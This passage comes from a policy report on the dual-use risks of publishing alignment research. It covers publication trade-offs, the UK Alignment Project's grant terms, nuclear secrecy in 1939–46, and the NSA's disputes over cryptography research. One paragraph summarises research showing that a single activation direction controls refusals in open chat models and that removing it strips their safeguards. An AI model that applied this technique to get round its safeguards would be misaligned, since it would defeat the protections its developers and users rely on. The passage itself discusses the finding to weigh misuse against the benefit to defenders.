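Soares's supporters answered that the clean record might only show how little the field had achieved. Interpretability had done little for capabilities, but it had not done much for alignment either. If both depend on the same understanding, they will advance together, and the early record is falsely reassuring. H3 and *Features as Rewards* are weak evidence for this view. Both show a path from understanding to engineering, but neither shows a large gain.

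Since then, two leading teams have moved away from the research Soares had most in mind. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., 2025) explains how Google DeepMind's team turned from ambitious reverse-engineering of networks to problems it can solve directly. Lindsey describes a similar change at Anthropic, towards work that should help safety within 18 months. Fewer people at these companies are therefore looking for a complete theory of neural networks, which would carry the greatest spillover risk, but more of them work close to the training of real models, where a useful finding can reach a product quickly.

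Anthropic still publishes a good deal, including preliminary results in *Circuits Updates* (2026) that the team compares to a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. A government institute that kept similar notes secret would be more restrictive than a company competing at the frontier.

Another argument from 2023 is that if a project would be harmful to publish, it is often better to do a different project. This matters more to a public funder than to a single researcher. A grant programme can act on it before spending any money, for example by favouring studies of deception over studies of why large models learn efficiently. The programme would miss some unexpected discoveries, but it would have fewer papers to suppress.

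### A worked decision

Suppose a team on a public grant works out how a language model keeps track of facts across a very long document. Safety researchers could use the finding to notice when a model is hiding something it has read. Engineers might use it to design a cheaper model. The decision depends on four quantities:

- S: the months of safety progress that publication adds, at the field's present pace.
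- p: the chance that the finding helps capabilities at all.
- C: the months by which it would then bring capabilities forward if nobody else ever found it.
- R: the months until an AI company would find it independently.

Publication cannot bring an idea forward by more than R, so the net benefit is

net benefit = S − p × min(C, R)

Both sides are measured in months because safety researchers lose a month of work for every month that powerful AI arrives early. Suppose S is 2 months, p is 20% and C is 12 months. If a company would have found the idea five months later anyway, the expected loss is 20% of 5 months, or 1 month, so publication produces a net gain of 1 month.

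The team could also share the finding only with vetted safety researchers. We assume this yields half the safety benefit of publishing, because fewer people work on the idea, and a quarter of the expected harm, because the finding may still leak. Keeping the finding entirely secret has a net value of zero.

| Months until independent rediscovery | Expected capability cost of publishing | Net benefit of publishing | Net benefit of sharing with vetted researchers |
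|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | +1.0 | +0.75 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 0 | +0.5 |
| 24 | 2.4 | −0.4 | +0.4 |

The best choice depends on how soon a company would rediscover the idea. Publication is better than secrecy if rediscovery would take less than ten months, and worse if it would take longer. It is better than vetted sharing only if rediscovery would take less than about seven months. Vetted sharing looks good here because the readers are safety researchers who build no commercial models. If they worked at the leading AI companies, vetted sharing could advance capabilities as much as full publication while providing only half the safety benefit, and publishing would be better in every row.

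When a finding is unlikely to help capabilities, the chance that someone else will rediscover it doesn't affect whether to publish. If p is 15%, the expected loss never exceeds 1.8 months, and publication is better than complete secrecy even if nobody else would have the idea. Most interpretability papers probably have a p well below 15%. But a few papers may carry most of the risk, so a reviewer who has approved fifty harmless ones still knows little about how risky the next one is.

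The formula also assumes that the company keeps its rediscovery secret. If a university would publish the same idea in five months, safety researchers would get it then, so publishing now helps safety less and also does less harm. In both real cases the time to rediscovery was probably short. Architecture researchers already used associative recall as a test, and Goodfire applied ordinary reinforcement learning to probes like those others had built for monitoring. A team that believes its idea is years ahead of everyone else's has reason to doubt this, since researchers tend to overrate their originality.

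### When publication helps defenders

Measuring spillover in months of progress doesn't account for deliberate misuse. The factors that Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe give for assessing misuse in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* include whether attackers would have found the knowledge anyway, whether they have the skill and resources to use it, whether an adequate defence exists, whether many people are ready to look for a solution, and whether that solution is easy to spread.

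An architecture such as H3 is of little use to a criminal, who cannot afford to train a large model from scratch. But in 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models and found that a single direction in the activations largely controlled whether each model refused a harmful request. Anyone with a copy of such a model can remove that direction with little computing power, after which the model stops refusing.

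Open models are hard to defend against this method, because their developers cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. A company that runs a model on its own computers has little to fear, because users never get access to the activations. Attackers could already remove an open model's safeguards by retraining it on a small set of examples, so the finding mostly made this easier rather than giving them a new ability. The finding also showed governments and developers that they should not rely on refusals in open models. A reviewer who applied the five factors would probably still have supported publication, but would have had good reason to warn the developers first.

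### Two groups that withheld their work

MIRI tried secrecy on a larger scale. In November 2018 it announced that most of its new research would be "nondisclosed by default", meaning that results would stay inside the institute unless someone made a specific case for releasing them. One aim of the research was to find new foundations for AI, easier to understand and align than networks trained in the usual way. If it had worked, it might also have shown others how to build more powerful systems. MIRI also wanted its researchers to think freely, without asking at every step whether an idea was safe to discuss in public, and to spend less time explaining themselves.

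Two years later MIRI reported that this line of research had made limited progress and had largely failed. MIRI's leaders no longer had enough confidence in the research to make it the institute's main effort. MIRI's public explanation was short because most of the work remained private.

Conjecture, a London company founded in 2022, adopted a milder policy that classed projects as secret, private or public. Only named people had access to secret work. The company published the policy so that others could copy or criticise it, and it still released some interpretability research that year. In 2023 it shifted to trying to build AI systems that reason in ways people can follow, and it described this approach publicly mostly in outline.

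The loss of feedback is easiest to see at MIRI. Outside researchers could not tell its staff that an approach had a flaw or that another group had already tried it. They also could not learn from a failed approach, so someone else may spend two years repeating it. Conjecture's policy made the company hard to judge, because outsiders could not distinguish a secret success from a failed project. Private donors and investors can accept that if they trust the people involved, but a government has to justify its spending to auditors and a legislature, and it would need reviewers with access to the secret work.

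Neither case shows that secrecy caused the disappointing results. MIRI had chosen a very ambitious problem, and plenty of ambitious research done openly also fails. Conjecture had to earn money as a company while its staff and plans changed. Neither organisation has a comparable counterpart that did the same work openly. The cases also cannot show that secrecy was unnecessary, because the public record would look the same if MIRI had kept a dangerous idea out of circulation.

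## The UK Alignment Project and open-science duties

The Alignment Project, a fund led by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), is the closest thing to a public alignment programme. Much of its money comes from taxpayers, whereas MIRI and Conjecture were spending private money. The fund accepts projects on two problems listed in UK AISI's *Our priority research areas*: stopping AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions they attempt, and designing systems that do not attempt them.

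The UK Alignment Project began in July 2025 with £15 million. According to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder in the field, had spent around $12 million on technical alignment and oversight the year before. By February 2026, new backers had raised the total to £27 million. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 applications and funded 60, about one in 13 of those submitted. The average grant was roughly £450,000. The government promised a second round for summer 2026, but the institute now considers a similar programme unlikely that year and expects to offer other academic grants instead.

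OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI says its money funds projects that reviewers had already vetted and did not influence the selection. Amazon's cloud business offered up to £5 million in computing credits. Anthropic, Microsoft, charities, investors and public bodies in three countries also contribute. Seven advisers guide the fund's research focus, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Shafi Goldwasser. Another adviser, Sydney Levine, works at Google DeepMind. The government lists a fourth, Zico Kolter, as a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, and he also sits on OpenAI's board.

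Ministers want some spillover from the fund. The UK government's announcement, *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, quotes Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, as hoping the fund would make AI more reliable and "more capable of delivering the growth" that the government had promised. It also describes lack of trust as one of the largest barriers to AI adoption, and alignment as the way to remove that barrier. The fund therefore has little reason to mark down a project because it would also make AI more useful.

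### What grantees agree to

UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which has published its standard agreement for the projects it pays for. Other backers may use different terms, so the agreement does not cover the whole fund.

Under this agreement, the grantee owns everything it produces. It may spend grant money on publishing its results but has no duty to publish them. Applicants asked about this before the first round, and the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) lists papers, code, experiments, prototypes and services as acceptable products. A project could therefore end with a working prototype and no paper. The grantee must give the institute a final report, but the agreement does not require anyone to publish it.

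Grantees report to the government every month on agreed performance measures, and most also have a monthly call with a research sponsor, an expert at the institute who follows the project. DSIT can share what it learns with any other department, or with contractors who promise confidentiality. It can also publicise details from the monthly reports, and it holds a permanent, free licence to publish the grantee's material to support other projects.

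On paper, DSIT has more power to spread a grantee's results than to hold them back. The agreement has no clause on pre-publication review and none that lets DSIT delay a paper. The grantee owns the results, though it must protect the department's confidential information.

DSIT does have indirect means of pressure. It pays monthly in arrears, and either side can end the grant with 30 working days' notice. The grantee needs permission to transfer an "asset" developed with the money, and a lawyer might argue that this includes a trained model, though the clause's drafters seem to have had equipment in mind. DSIT can also demand its money back if an employee of the grantee brings the department into disrepute. None of these terms stops a determined researcher from posting a paper, and DSIT could use the disrepute clause only afterwards.

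Two applicants asked whether they would need approval to publish. The institute answered that it would settle any restrictions case by case, depending on the funding source and the type of project, and advised them to check with the funder before releasing results. A particular grant could therefore carry a special condition, but the institute gave no criteria for imposing one, no time limit and no route of appeal. The most likely explanation is that nobody designed the terms with dangerous results in mind. Much of the agreement is standard language for government grants, and the published copy still has an official's query about the default clause in its margin.

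The published criteria for an award also leave out spillover. The five listed in the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* are relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use, and the team's ability to deliver. The feasibility criterion mentions "potential risks", but in a sentence about technical and logistical obstacles. Under practical use, applicants should explain how they will disseminate their findings, so a plan to publish widely helps an application. Individual sponsors or reviewers may have asked about capabilities anyway, and each backer can add its own criteria.

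One funded project could advance both alignment and capabilities. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are studying optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a model's parameters during training. Developers can't easily predict which of many possible solutions today's optimisers will reach. The solutions reached by Silverstein and Ganguli's optimiser, Energy Conserving Descent, should follow a known probability distribution, which might let developers steer training away from misaligned ones. The project will also test whether a change to the attention layers makes training settle faster and improves performance. If that works in large models, every developer could train better models for less money. UK AISI described this possible gain when it announced the award, presenting the project as one of three examples of the research it was funding.

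The UK AI Security Institute is more guarded about research by its own staff. In *Our Research Agenda*, it says the work is too sensitive for it to publish all its methods and objectives, and it omits details of its research on dual-use science, meaning scientific abilities that could also help someone build a weapon. It shares findings with other parts of the British government, the US government, national security partners and AI developers. The grant terms do not set up a similar channel for university teams with sensitive results.

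### Public-access rules

Public funders also have general rules on access to research, in addition to the terms of individual grants. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder, has such rules, and the European Union attaches its own conditions to grants from Horizon Europe, its main research programme. In the United States, the White House told federal agencies in a 2022 memorandum to stop letting publishers delay free access to federally funded papers by up to 12 months, with new rules to take effect by the end of 2025.

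| Funder | Published articles | Research data | Accepted reasons for withholding data |
|---|---|---|---|
| UKRI | Free to read on publication | Open with as few restrictions as possible | Legal, ethical and commercial constraints |
| US federal agencies | Free to read on publication | Public at the same time as the article they support | Legal, privacy, ethical, technical, intellectual property and security limits |
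| Horizon Europe | Free to read on publication | "As open as possible, as closed as necessary" | Security rules, the EU's competitive interests, and the researchers' legitimate interests, including commercial ones |

Only the American and European lists name security. A British team that wanted to withhold data because criminals might use them would have to present this as a legal or ethical constraint, and probably could. UKRI's rule on articles has no general security exemption, but one is hardly necessary because the rule applies only to work that researchers choose to submit to a journal or conference.

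Most open-access duties determine who can read a paper once it exists, and on what terms, but leave the decision to write it with the researcher. Some funders also have a softer expectation that researchers will publish. UKRI's standard conditions call for publication in line with normal academic practice, and the US National Science Foundation expects grantees to submit significant findings for publication promptly. Neither sets a deadline, and "normal academic practice" allows a team to spend another six months on checks. NSDD-189, the US government's long-standing policy on fundamental research, limits the state's power to restrict results but does not oblige anyone to release them.

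Horizon Europe comes closest to imposing a real duty to publish. Its grantees must disseminate their results as soon as is feasible, subject to security rules, the protection of intellectual property and legitimate interests. A team that wants to keep data closed must explain why in its data management plan. Unlike under the Alignment Project's published procedure, applicants also complete a security self-assessment, and the European Commission can send a worrying proposal to security experts before the award. The experts can recommend classification or restrictions on particular outputs. However, the screening covers recognised security subjects, and a project to make chatbots more honest would probably pass without comment.

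All these rules fit AI research poorly. They centre on the peer-reviewed article, but AI researchers usually post a preprint, often with code, months before a journal or conference accepts the work. By the time the duty of free access applies, interested companies have had months to read the paper. It is also unclear whether a trained model's weights, or parameters, count as research data, although they may be the part of the work most useful to a criminal.

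UKRI is one of the Alignment Project's backers, so its open-access policy should apply to the projects it funds. DSIT's agreement does not mention open access.

### The case for publishing alignment research

Since the rules leave the choice mostly to researchers, the argument for openness depends on what publication achieves. The most obvious benefit is independent checking. Developers test their own alignment methods on their own models and have a commercial interest in the result. Public money can pay for others to try to break those methods, provided they are published. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), which the Alignment Project helped to fund, examines a way of instilling good behaviour in a model after its general training and before its final tuning. It cites alignment posts by OpenAI and Anthropic, and is itself public, so anyone can check it for mistakes.

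Open work also brings people into a small field. The fund invited specialists who had never considered alignment, and the winners include economists and mathematicians. Dirk Bergemann at Yale and Stephen Morris at MIT, for example, are applying the economics of incentives and information to the control of AI systems. Researchers like these can read about the problem and judge whether their tools suit it. Few would do so if they first had to spend six months obtaining a security clearance. The number of applications is evidence of interest, though the offer of up to £1 million surely helped.

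The third benefit matters most to a government without a model of its own. Britain cannot order a laboratory in California or Hangzhou to train its models differently, but any laboratory can use a published method free of charge, including those of companies such as Google and Meta that do not back the fund. Companies can also ignore a published method, and they are much more likely to adopt one that improves their products, as they did with RLHF. A law might be needed to get them to adopt a technique that made models more honest but worse at long tasks. Spillover can therefore help a safety method spread, though it also adds to the worry about faster progress.

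The benefits of publication depend on the kind of result. A paper showing that a popular method fails under pressure provides nearly all the value of outside checking and gives little help to anyone building a stronger model. A training recipe is useful only once it is published, or at least shared with developers, and accounts for most of the capabilities spillover. The Alignment Project funds both kinds of work, and its published terms do not distinguish between them.

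### One grantee under the rules

Suppose the university team from the start of this report, which trained a model to describe its own work honestly, has a six-month, £300,000 grant from DSIT. Its application promised a paper and public code, which counted in its favour. In the third month, the team finds that the model can also keep working on tasks it used to fail.

The monthly report covers the agreed measures, which concern honesty, so the team could leave out the other finding without clearly breaching the agreement. If the lead researcher mentions it to the research sponsor anyway, the sponsor's colleagues can tell Britain's National Cyber Security Centre the same day. The colleagues also ask the team to wait three months before publishing so that the centre can study the risk to hospitals and other targets.

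The team may refuse. Unless the team's grant includes a special condition, DSIT can end the funding but cannot block the paper, and the researchers would still own the method. DSIT might threaten to reclaim the £300,000, arguing that publication had brought the department into disrepute. That claim would be weak against a team that had done what its application promised, though a cautious university might give in.

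Suppose an AI company offers the university £2 million to keep the method secret and license it to nobody else. DSIT's terms don't require the university to publish, so it could agree to keep the method secret. It could not offer full exclusivity, because the government's licence is irrevocable. DSIT could also publish the method itself, as long as it did so to support other projects.

The rules would differ somewhat if the money came from another funder. If UKRI had paid half the salaries, a three-month delay would not breach any rules, but any article would have to be free to read. A US agency would let the team publish the article but withhold sensitive data on security grounds. With a Horizon Europe grant, the researchers would normally have to give their partners 15 days' notice before publishing, and a partner could object if publication would significantly harm its legitimate interests.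 The researchers would also need a reason to withhold their results for long, and a request from a national cyber agency might not count as a security rule unless it had legal force.

In practice, the decision whether to delay publication would probably fall to the lead researcher, who has the least information about the danger and a personal stake in publishing. In its application form, the Alignment Project asks for links to an applicant's five most relevant research outputs. A researcher who agreed to wait would have one fewer output to list when applying for the next grant.

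## Nuclear fission and secrecy by law

Nuclear physicists faced a similar decision in 1939, before any government had told them what to do. They first tried to keep their results secret by agreement. After the war, the US Congress passed a law that makes some knowledge secret from the moment anyone has it. People who want secrecy for AI research cite both as precedents.

### The voluntary silence of 1939 and 1940

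In January 1939 physicists learned that a uranium nucleus can split when a neutron hits it. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, saw that if each split released more neutrons, a chain reaction might follow, and perhaps a bomb. He wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing about fission. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) reports that Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, replied "Nuts!" Fermi thought a chain reaction unlikely and considered publication basic to scientific morality.

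In February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, whose group was working on the same question, and said that a telegram might follow. No telegram came for weeks, and in March the French group published its finding that fission does release neutrons. The Columbia group had found the same, but asked the journal *Physical Review* to delay its papers. On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris a full proposal. Authors would submit papers as usual, to establish who was first, but journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately.

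Leading British physicists agreed to the pact, and Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts. Joliot-Curie refused. He disliked secrecy on principle, and his group feared that someone would break the pact and take the credit, along with the money for developing nuclear power. They also doubted that privately circulated papers would stay out of Germany and the Soviet Union. Weart adds that an American news release had wrongly convinced them that a team in Washington had already announced the crucial result. The US government's official account of 1945, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, instead attributes his refusal to a letter that reached *Physical Review* before all the Americans had joined the pact.

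On 22 April French physicists published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Physicists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and both countries began official research.

Once war broke out, British, French and German scientists stopped publishing on fission, but Americans carried on. A US government committee on uranium left censorship to the physicists. In May 1940 Louis Turner at Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor would turn common uranium into a new element, later named plutonium, that could also undergo fission. Turner agreed to withhold it. In June two physicists at Berkeley published work on the first step of the same process because they had not realised it was relevant to fission.

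The protests that followed helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, to set up a review committee under the National Research Council. Editors sent him papers on fission, and his committee circulated them by post, released the harmless ones and held back the rest. Papers held back would keep their original dates when published, as Turner's did in 1946. Szilard had also suggested extra pay for young physicists, who had more to lose by not publishing. According to APS News (2024), the army itself asked to relax the wartime restrictions in spring 1946.

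Breit had no legal powers. His system worked because nearly every important American physics paper passed through one editor's office, and because France was falling to the German army as he wrote his letters.

### What the silence achieved

The best-known argument that the silence mattered concerns graphite. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. In spring 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few, so graphite could work as a moderator. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to withhold the figure, but a senior colleague persuaded him to do so. In January 1941 Walther Bothe in Heidelberg measured a much higher absorption, and Germany turned to heavy water, which it never had enough of. Weart thought that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

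Later research makes this unlikely. In *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) recalculated both countries' measurements of how readily carbon nuclei absorb neutrons. Bothe's figure for carbon was 7.5 millibarns, close to the 7.8 that a German colleague had calculated as the most a reactor could tolerate. The correct figure for pure carbon is about 3.2. Bothe's graphite contained boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly, and he attributed most of the boron's absorption to the carbon.

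Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, found the boron within months, and the German army knew about the boron when it rejected graphite in February 1942. Its reviewers thought purer graphite was practically impossible to make. On corrected figures, the German graphite had a neutron absorption cross-section of 7.7 millibarns, compared with 4.1 for the purest American grade. The American suppliers had found an unusually clean petroleum coke in Pennsylvania, whereas Germany's imports of American coke had stopped in January 1940.

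Fermi's figure might have led the Germans to look for boron sooner, but it could not have provided the coke they needed. Historians had already disagreed about Bothe's role. Richard Rhodes thought his measurement might have diverted the German programme, while Mark Walker warned against accepting Werner Heisenberg's post-war attempts to blame him. The silence may also have misled Britain, which followed French refugees in preferring heavy water.

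A halt in publication can also reveal a secret. In 1940 Georgy Flyorov and a colleague in the Soviet Union discovered that uranium sometimes splits spontaneously, and nobody in America responded. Meer's *The development of the Soviet atomic bomb* recounts that Flyorov later searched foreign journals for work on fission and found none. He concluded that the Americans were building a bomb, and in 1942 he urged Stalin to start a programme. The Soviet physicist Igor Golovin, quoted by the bookseller JF Ptak Science Books, called the lack of an American response one of the things that convinced the Soviets.

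The inference was real, but Moscow had other sources. Spies' reports on British and American atomic research reached Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, in 1941, according to History Today's *Radioactive Leak*, though he suspected a trick. That February, *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* (Maslov, 1941) had already asked for a military programme, citing research published mostly abroad. According to an archive's summary of a wartime letter by Kurchatov, the Soviet project's scientific director, Soviet scientists and intelligence reports both prompted Stalin's first small programme. Flyorov's letter probably helped, but Stalin might well have acted without it.

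### Secret from birth

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a legal category called restricted data. It covers the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons, the production of material for them and the use of that material for power, except anything the government has cleared for publication. The Act also ended most wartime sharing with Britain.

Information is ordinarily classified only if the government owns or controls it and an official, acting under the president's rules, decides that its release would damage national security. CITP Blog's *AI "Born Secret"?* explains that the law treats certain nuclear weapons information, known as restricted data, as classified from its creation without any such decision, whoever develops it and however they do so. A physicist who works out a bomb design on her own may therefore have no right to publish it, even if she has never seen a government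 document.

The rules are also harder to change. When the Department of Energy wanted to move some information about nuclear weapons back into the restricted category, it had to ask Congress to amend the Act (Aftergood, 2012, *Congress Will Allow Energy Dept to Reclassify Nuke Info*).

In 1979 the government tried to enforce the law against a private author. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist without a security clearance, had worked out the principle of the hydrogen bomb from public sources and interviews, and had written an article about it for *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin. The government sued, and in March a federal judge, Robert Warren, forbade publication. American courts very rarely allow such an order, known as a prior restraint. Warren reasoned that wrongly allowing the article could contribute to nuclear war, which would be far worse than wrongly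 suppressing it.

The order lasted about six months. Other people began working out the same design, and a researcher found declassified bomb reports on open shelves in the Los Alamos library. In September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter from Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, containing much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published the article in November. No higher court decided whether Congress may make a private citizen's own deductions secret.

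The government's lawsuit had confirmed that Morland was broadly right, which gave others a reason to look into his claims. But no country is known to have used the article to build a hydrogen bomb. Anyone who tried would still have needed plutonium or enriched uranium, and years of engineering.

### The argument for similar secrecy in AI

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for treating AI research this way in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 series of essays. In one of them, *The Project*, he predicts that the US government will take charge of building AGI by 2027 or 2028, with a few hundred core researchers at a secure site. He argues that no private company can protect its work from a determined Chinese intelligence service, but that a government can vet staff thoroughly, monitor them and threaten leakers with prison.

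Another essay in the series, *Lock Down the Labs*, focuses on "algorithmic secrets", the technical breakthroughs behind new models. Aschenbrenner thinks that stealing them could help China as much as having ten times more computing power. He thinks they can be protected, because perhaps only dozens of people at a company need the details of any one breakthrough, and trading firms already protect ideas that someone could explain in an hour. He thinks security that slows American research by 10% is better than losing the whole lead. His main historical example is the graphite story, and he calls Germany's choice of heavy water decisive, but on the evidence of Park and colleagues the example does not support his argument.

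The tenfold figure also implies a long lead. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the RAND research institute, reports that better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given result about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, a one-year lead is equivalent to 2.8 times as much computing, and a tenfold advantage requires a lead of about 27 months. Aschenbrenner expects new training methods to add to this advantage. But OpenAI showed its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a competitor and published its training method four months later.

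*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) also calls for deeper government involvement, on the grounds that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company. If so, a publication ban alone would keep results from universities and allies but not from China.

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) proposes the closest AI equivalent of the 1946 Act. Government agencies could classify dangerous AI research, including work done outside government, and researchers could publish only what the agencies released. Mark and Scher call the Atomic Energy Act a ready precedent, but they expect such a scheme to face difficulty in court. It would be a prior restraint, so the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. That would be hard to prove for an alignment method, which does harm only if someone else later uses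 it to train a model and then misuses the model.

Other proposals borrow less from the Act. de La Bruyère (2025) praises the 1954 revision, which let private companies use nuclear technology under federal supervision. The proposed ATOMIC Act would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI systems for nuclear risks (Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act*, 2026), but it would not make AI research secret. According to CITP Blog, the existing law may already apply to AI in one narrow area, since a model could produce restricted nuclear information.

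Some critics doubt that Manhattan Project secrecy is practical for AI. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* notes that nearly half of top AI researchers come from China by some measures, which could make it impossible to give many of them security clearances. Engineers who dislike living under guard can join a start-up instead. Customers also need access to the finished models, and a rival can train its own model on the outputs. Sella Nevo, who works on AI security at RAND, replies in the same article that the strictest measures would cover only the small groups who handle a model's weights. Those measures would do less to protect a research method, because the people who invented it can remember it.

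*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* asks which hard step the United States could stop China from reproducing. Common Dreams' *No, We Don't Need a New Manhattan Project for AI* also objects, on political grounds, arguing that wartime secrecy suppressed scientists' dissent and damaged democracy. It also points out that the fear of a German bomb, which had justified the Manhattan Project, was largely unfounded by the time the work gathered pace.

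### When secrecy could hold

Physicists quickly rediscovered one another's ideas. The Paris and Columbia groups detected fission neutrons within weeks of each other, and in July 1940 Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker in Germany came close to the idea that Turner had withheld in May. Secrecy could still matter, because building a weapon from the idea took scarce materials and a huge industrial effort that only a few states could attempt. A new AI training method is much easier to put to use, because many companies already have the computers and engineers, and their customers will pay for the improvement at once. These companies can also publish on their own websites, so no editor can withhold their papers as Breit's journals did.

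According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, an AI technique is easier to keep secret if it is too large to memorise, if few people need it and if outsiders cannot detect it in the product. The secret's value depends on how soon someone else will discover it. They see no strong link between a technique's importance and how easy it is to protect, and note that some of the most important ideas could leak in a conversation at a party. They cite RLHF as one method that would have given a thief a lasting advantage.

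For a public alignment programme, it also matters whether the government can use the result without giving it to a developer. The table applies these tests to three kinds of result. The last column is a rough judgement.

| Alignment result | Easy to explain in conversation? | Visible in a product? | Useful to a government that keeps it? | How long secrecy might hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A simple method for training honesty | Yes | Yes, because the model also does better on long tasks | Hardly | Months |
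| A complex training system with thousands of lines of code | Only in outline | Partly | Hardly | Perhaps a year or two |
| A private set of tests for deception | No | No | Yes, for checking companies' models | Years, if developers never see the questions |

The honesty method from the opening example does badly on every criterion for secrecy. Several university researchers know it, a sentence or two is enough to explain it, and any company that used it would advertise the results. The private tests are more like a nuclear secret, because a few officials can hold and use them without telling anyone how they work. They also have little capabilities spillover, so the alignment results that a government could most easily keep secret are mostly ones that would not speed up AI development if they leaked.

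## Cryptography research and the NSA

Congress made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment it is created, even when private researchers produce it. It has never passed a similar law for cryptography, the study of codes and ciphers, but the US National Security Agency (NSA) has still sought control over unclassified research in the field. Its officials were concerned in the late 1970s about professors designing ciphers that the agency might be unable to break, and in 2026 about AI models that find weaknesses in ciphers already in use.

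The NSA has always had two functions, according to *NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015). It intercepts and reads foreign communications, and it protects American ones. These functions conflict when a strong cipher becomes public, because a cipher that protects an American bank's data also protects a foreign embassy's.

### The letter of 1977

Before the mid-1970s, most serious American work on cryptography took place in secret. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published a method that lets people who have never met exchange secret messages. The following year Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT devised a practical cipher of this type. Online shopping and banking came to depend on such methods.

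In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which published many of the new cryptography papers and was planning a conference for October. He warned that American arms export rules covered technical information about ciphers as well as cipher machines, so engineers might need a government licence to publish such information or present it to an audience that included foreigners. Meyer signed as an ordinary member of the institute, but a journalist found out that he worked for the NSA. The agency said he had acted on his own, and a Senate committee later found no evidence to the contrary.

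Hellman had already tried to avoid conflict with the NSA. In a memo described by Stanford Magazine, he told a university lawyer that NSA staff would not tell him which areas of research to avoid. A list of forbidden topics would have shown foreign governments where to look, but without one a cooperative researcher had no way to comply. The lawyer, John Schwartz, replied a few days later that publishing would not in itself break federal law. Neither the Atomic Energy Act nor the executive order on classified information seemed to prohibit publishing unclassified research on cryptography. That left the export rules, and nobody knew whether they could lawfully apply to a scientific paper.

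Schwartz advised Hellman to present his two students' work himself, because a professor could better survive a long court case. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) also records that the presentation went ahead after this consultation. Nobody prosecuted Hellman. In May 1978 Justice Department lawyers advised the White House that using the export rules to stop scientists from publishing their own ideas would be an unconstitutional prior restraint. The letter still led MIT to hold back copies of the paper on its new cipher for several months, although thousands of *Scientific American* readers had written in for it.

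### Two secrecy orders

The NSA had more power over inventors, because the Patent Office can forbid them to disclose an invention. In April 1978 the office issued two secrecy orders at the agency's request. One went to George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, who had applied for a patent on an encryption device. The other went to Carl Nicolai and his colleagues in Seattle, who wanted to sell a cheap voice scrambler. Davida faced a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he discussed his invention, according to the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982). The Patent Office did not justify the order or tell him how long it would last or whether he could appeal.

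An internal history quoted in Schneier on Security's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021) shows that the Nicolai case divided the NSA. Neither the research directorate nor the one that protected American communications wanted to classify the scrambler. Howard Rosenblum, a senior official, pointed out that a secrecy order would come too late because so many similar systems were already public. But the agency's director, Bobby Inman, decided to "err on the side of national security" and requested the order.

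Both inventors protested, and the press took up their cases. The Patent Office withdrew the order against Davida in June and the one against Nicolai in October. Such public fights were unusual, although between 4,100 and 5,100 secrecy orders were in force throughout the 1960s and most of the 1970s, according to U.S. Congress figures. Most of the other orders probably covered work by defence contractors, whose main customer already knew about the invention. Davida and Nicolai had much more to lose, because a professor needs to publish and a small firm needs to sell.

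### Funding and voluntary review

A funder can also control research by attaching conditions to its money. In 1975, according to the National Academies, a National Science Foundation (NSF) grantee asked whether the NSA alone had legal authority to fund cryptography. It did not, but the NSF began sending the NSA proposals for technical review. When Adleman applied to the NSF for further funding in 1980, he learned that the NSA wanted to pay for the cryptographic part of his work. He refused because he feared that the NSA would want a say over what he published. After the story reached the newspapers, the two agencies agreed that both would fund cryptography, and the NSF paid for Adleman's research.

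The dispute was about the terms of the funding, since Adleman would have done the same mathematics for either agency. A similar question could arise in the UK Alignment Project, where any limits on publishing depend partly on which backer funds a team.

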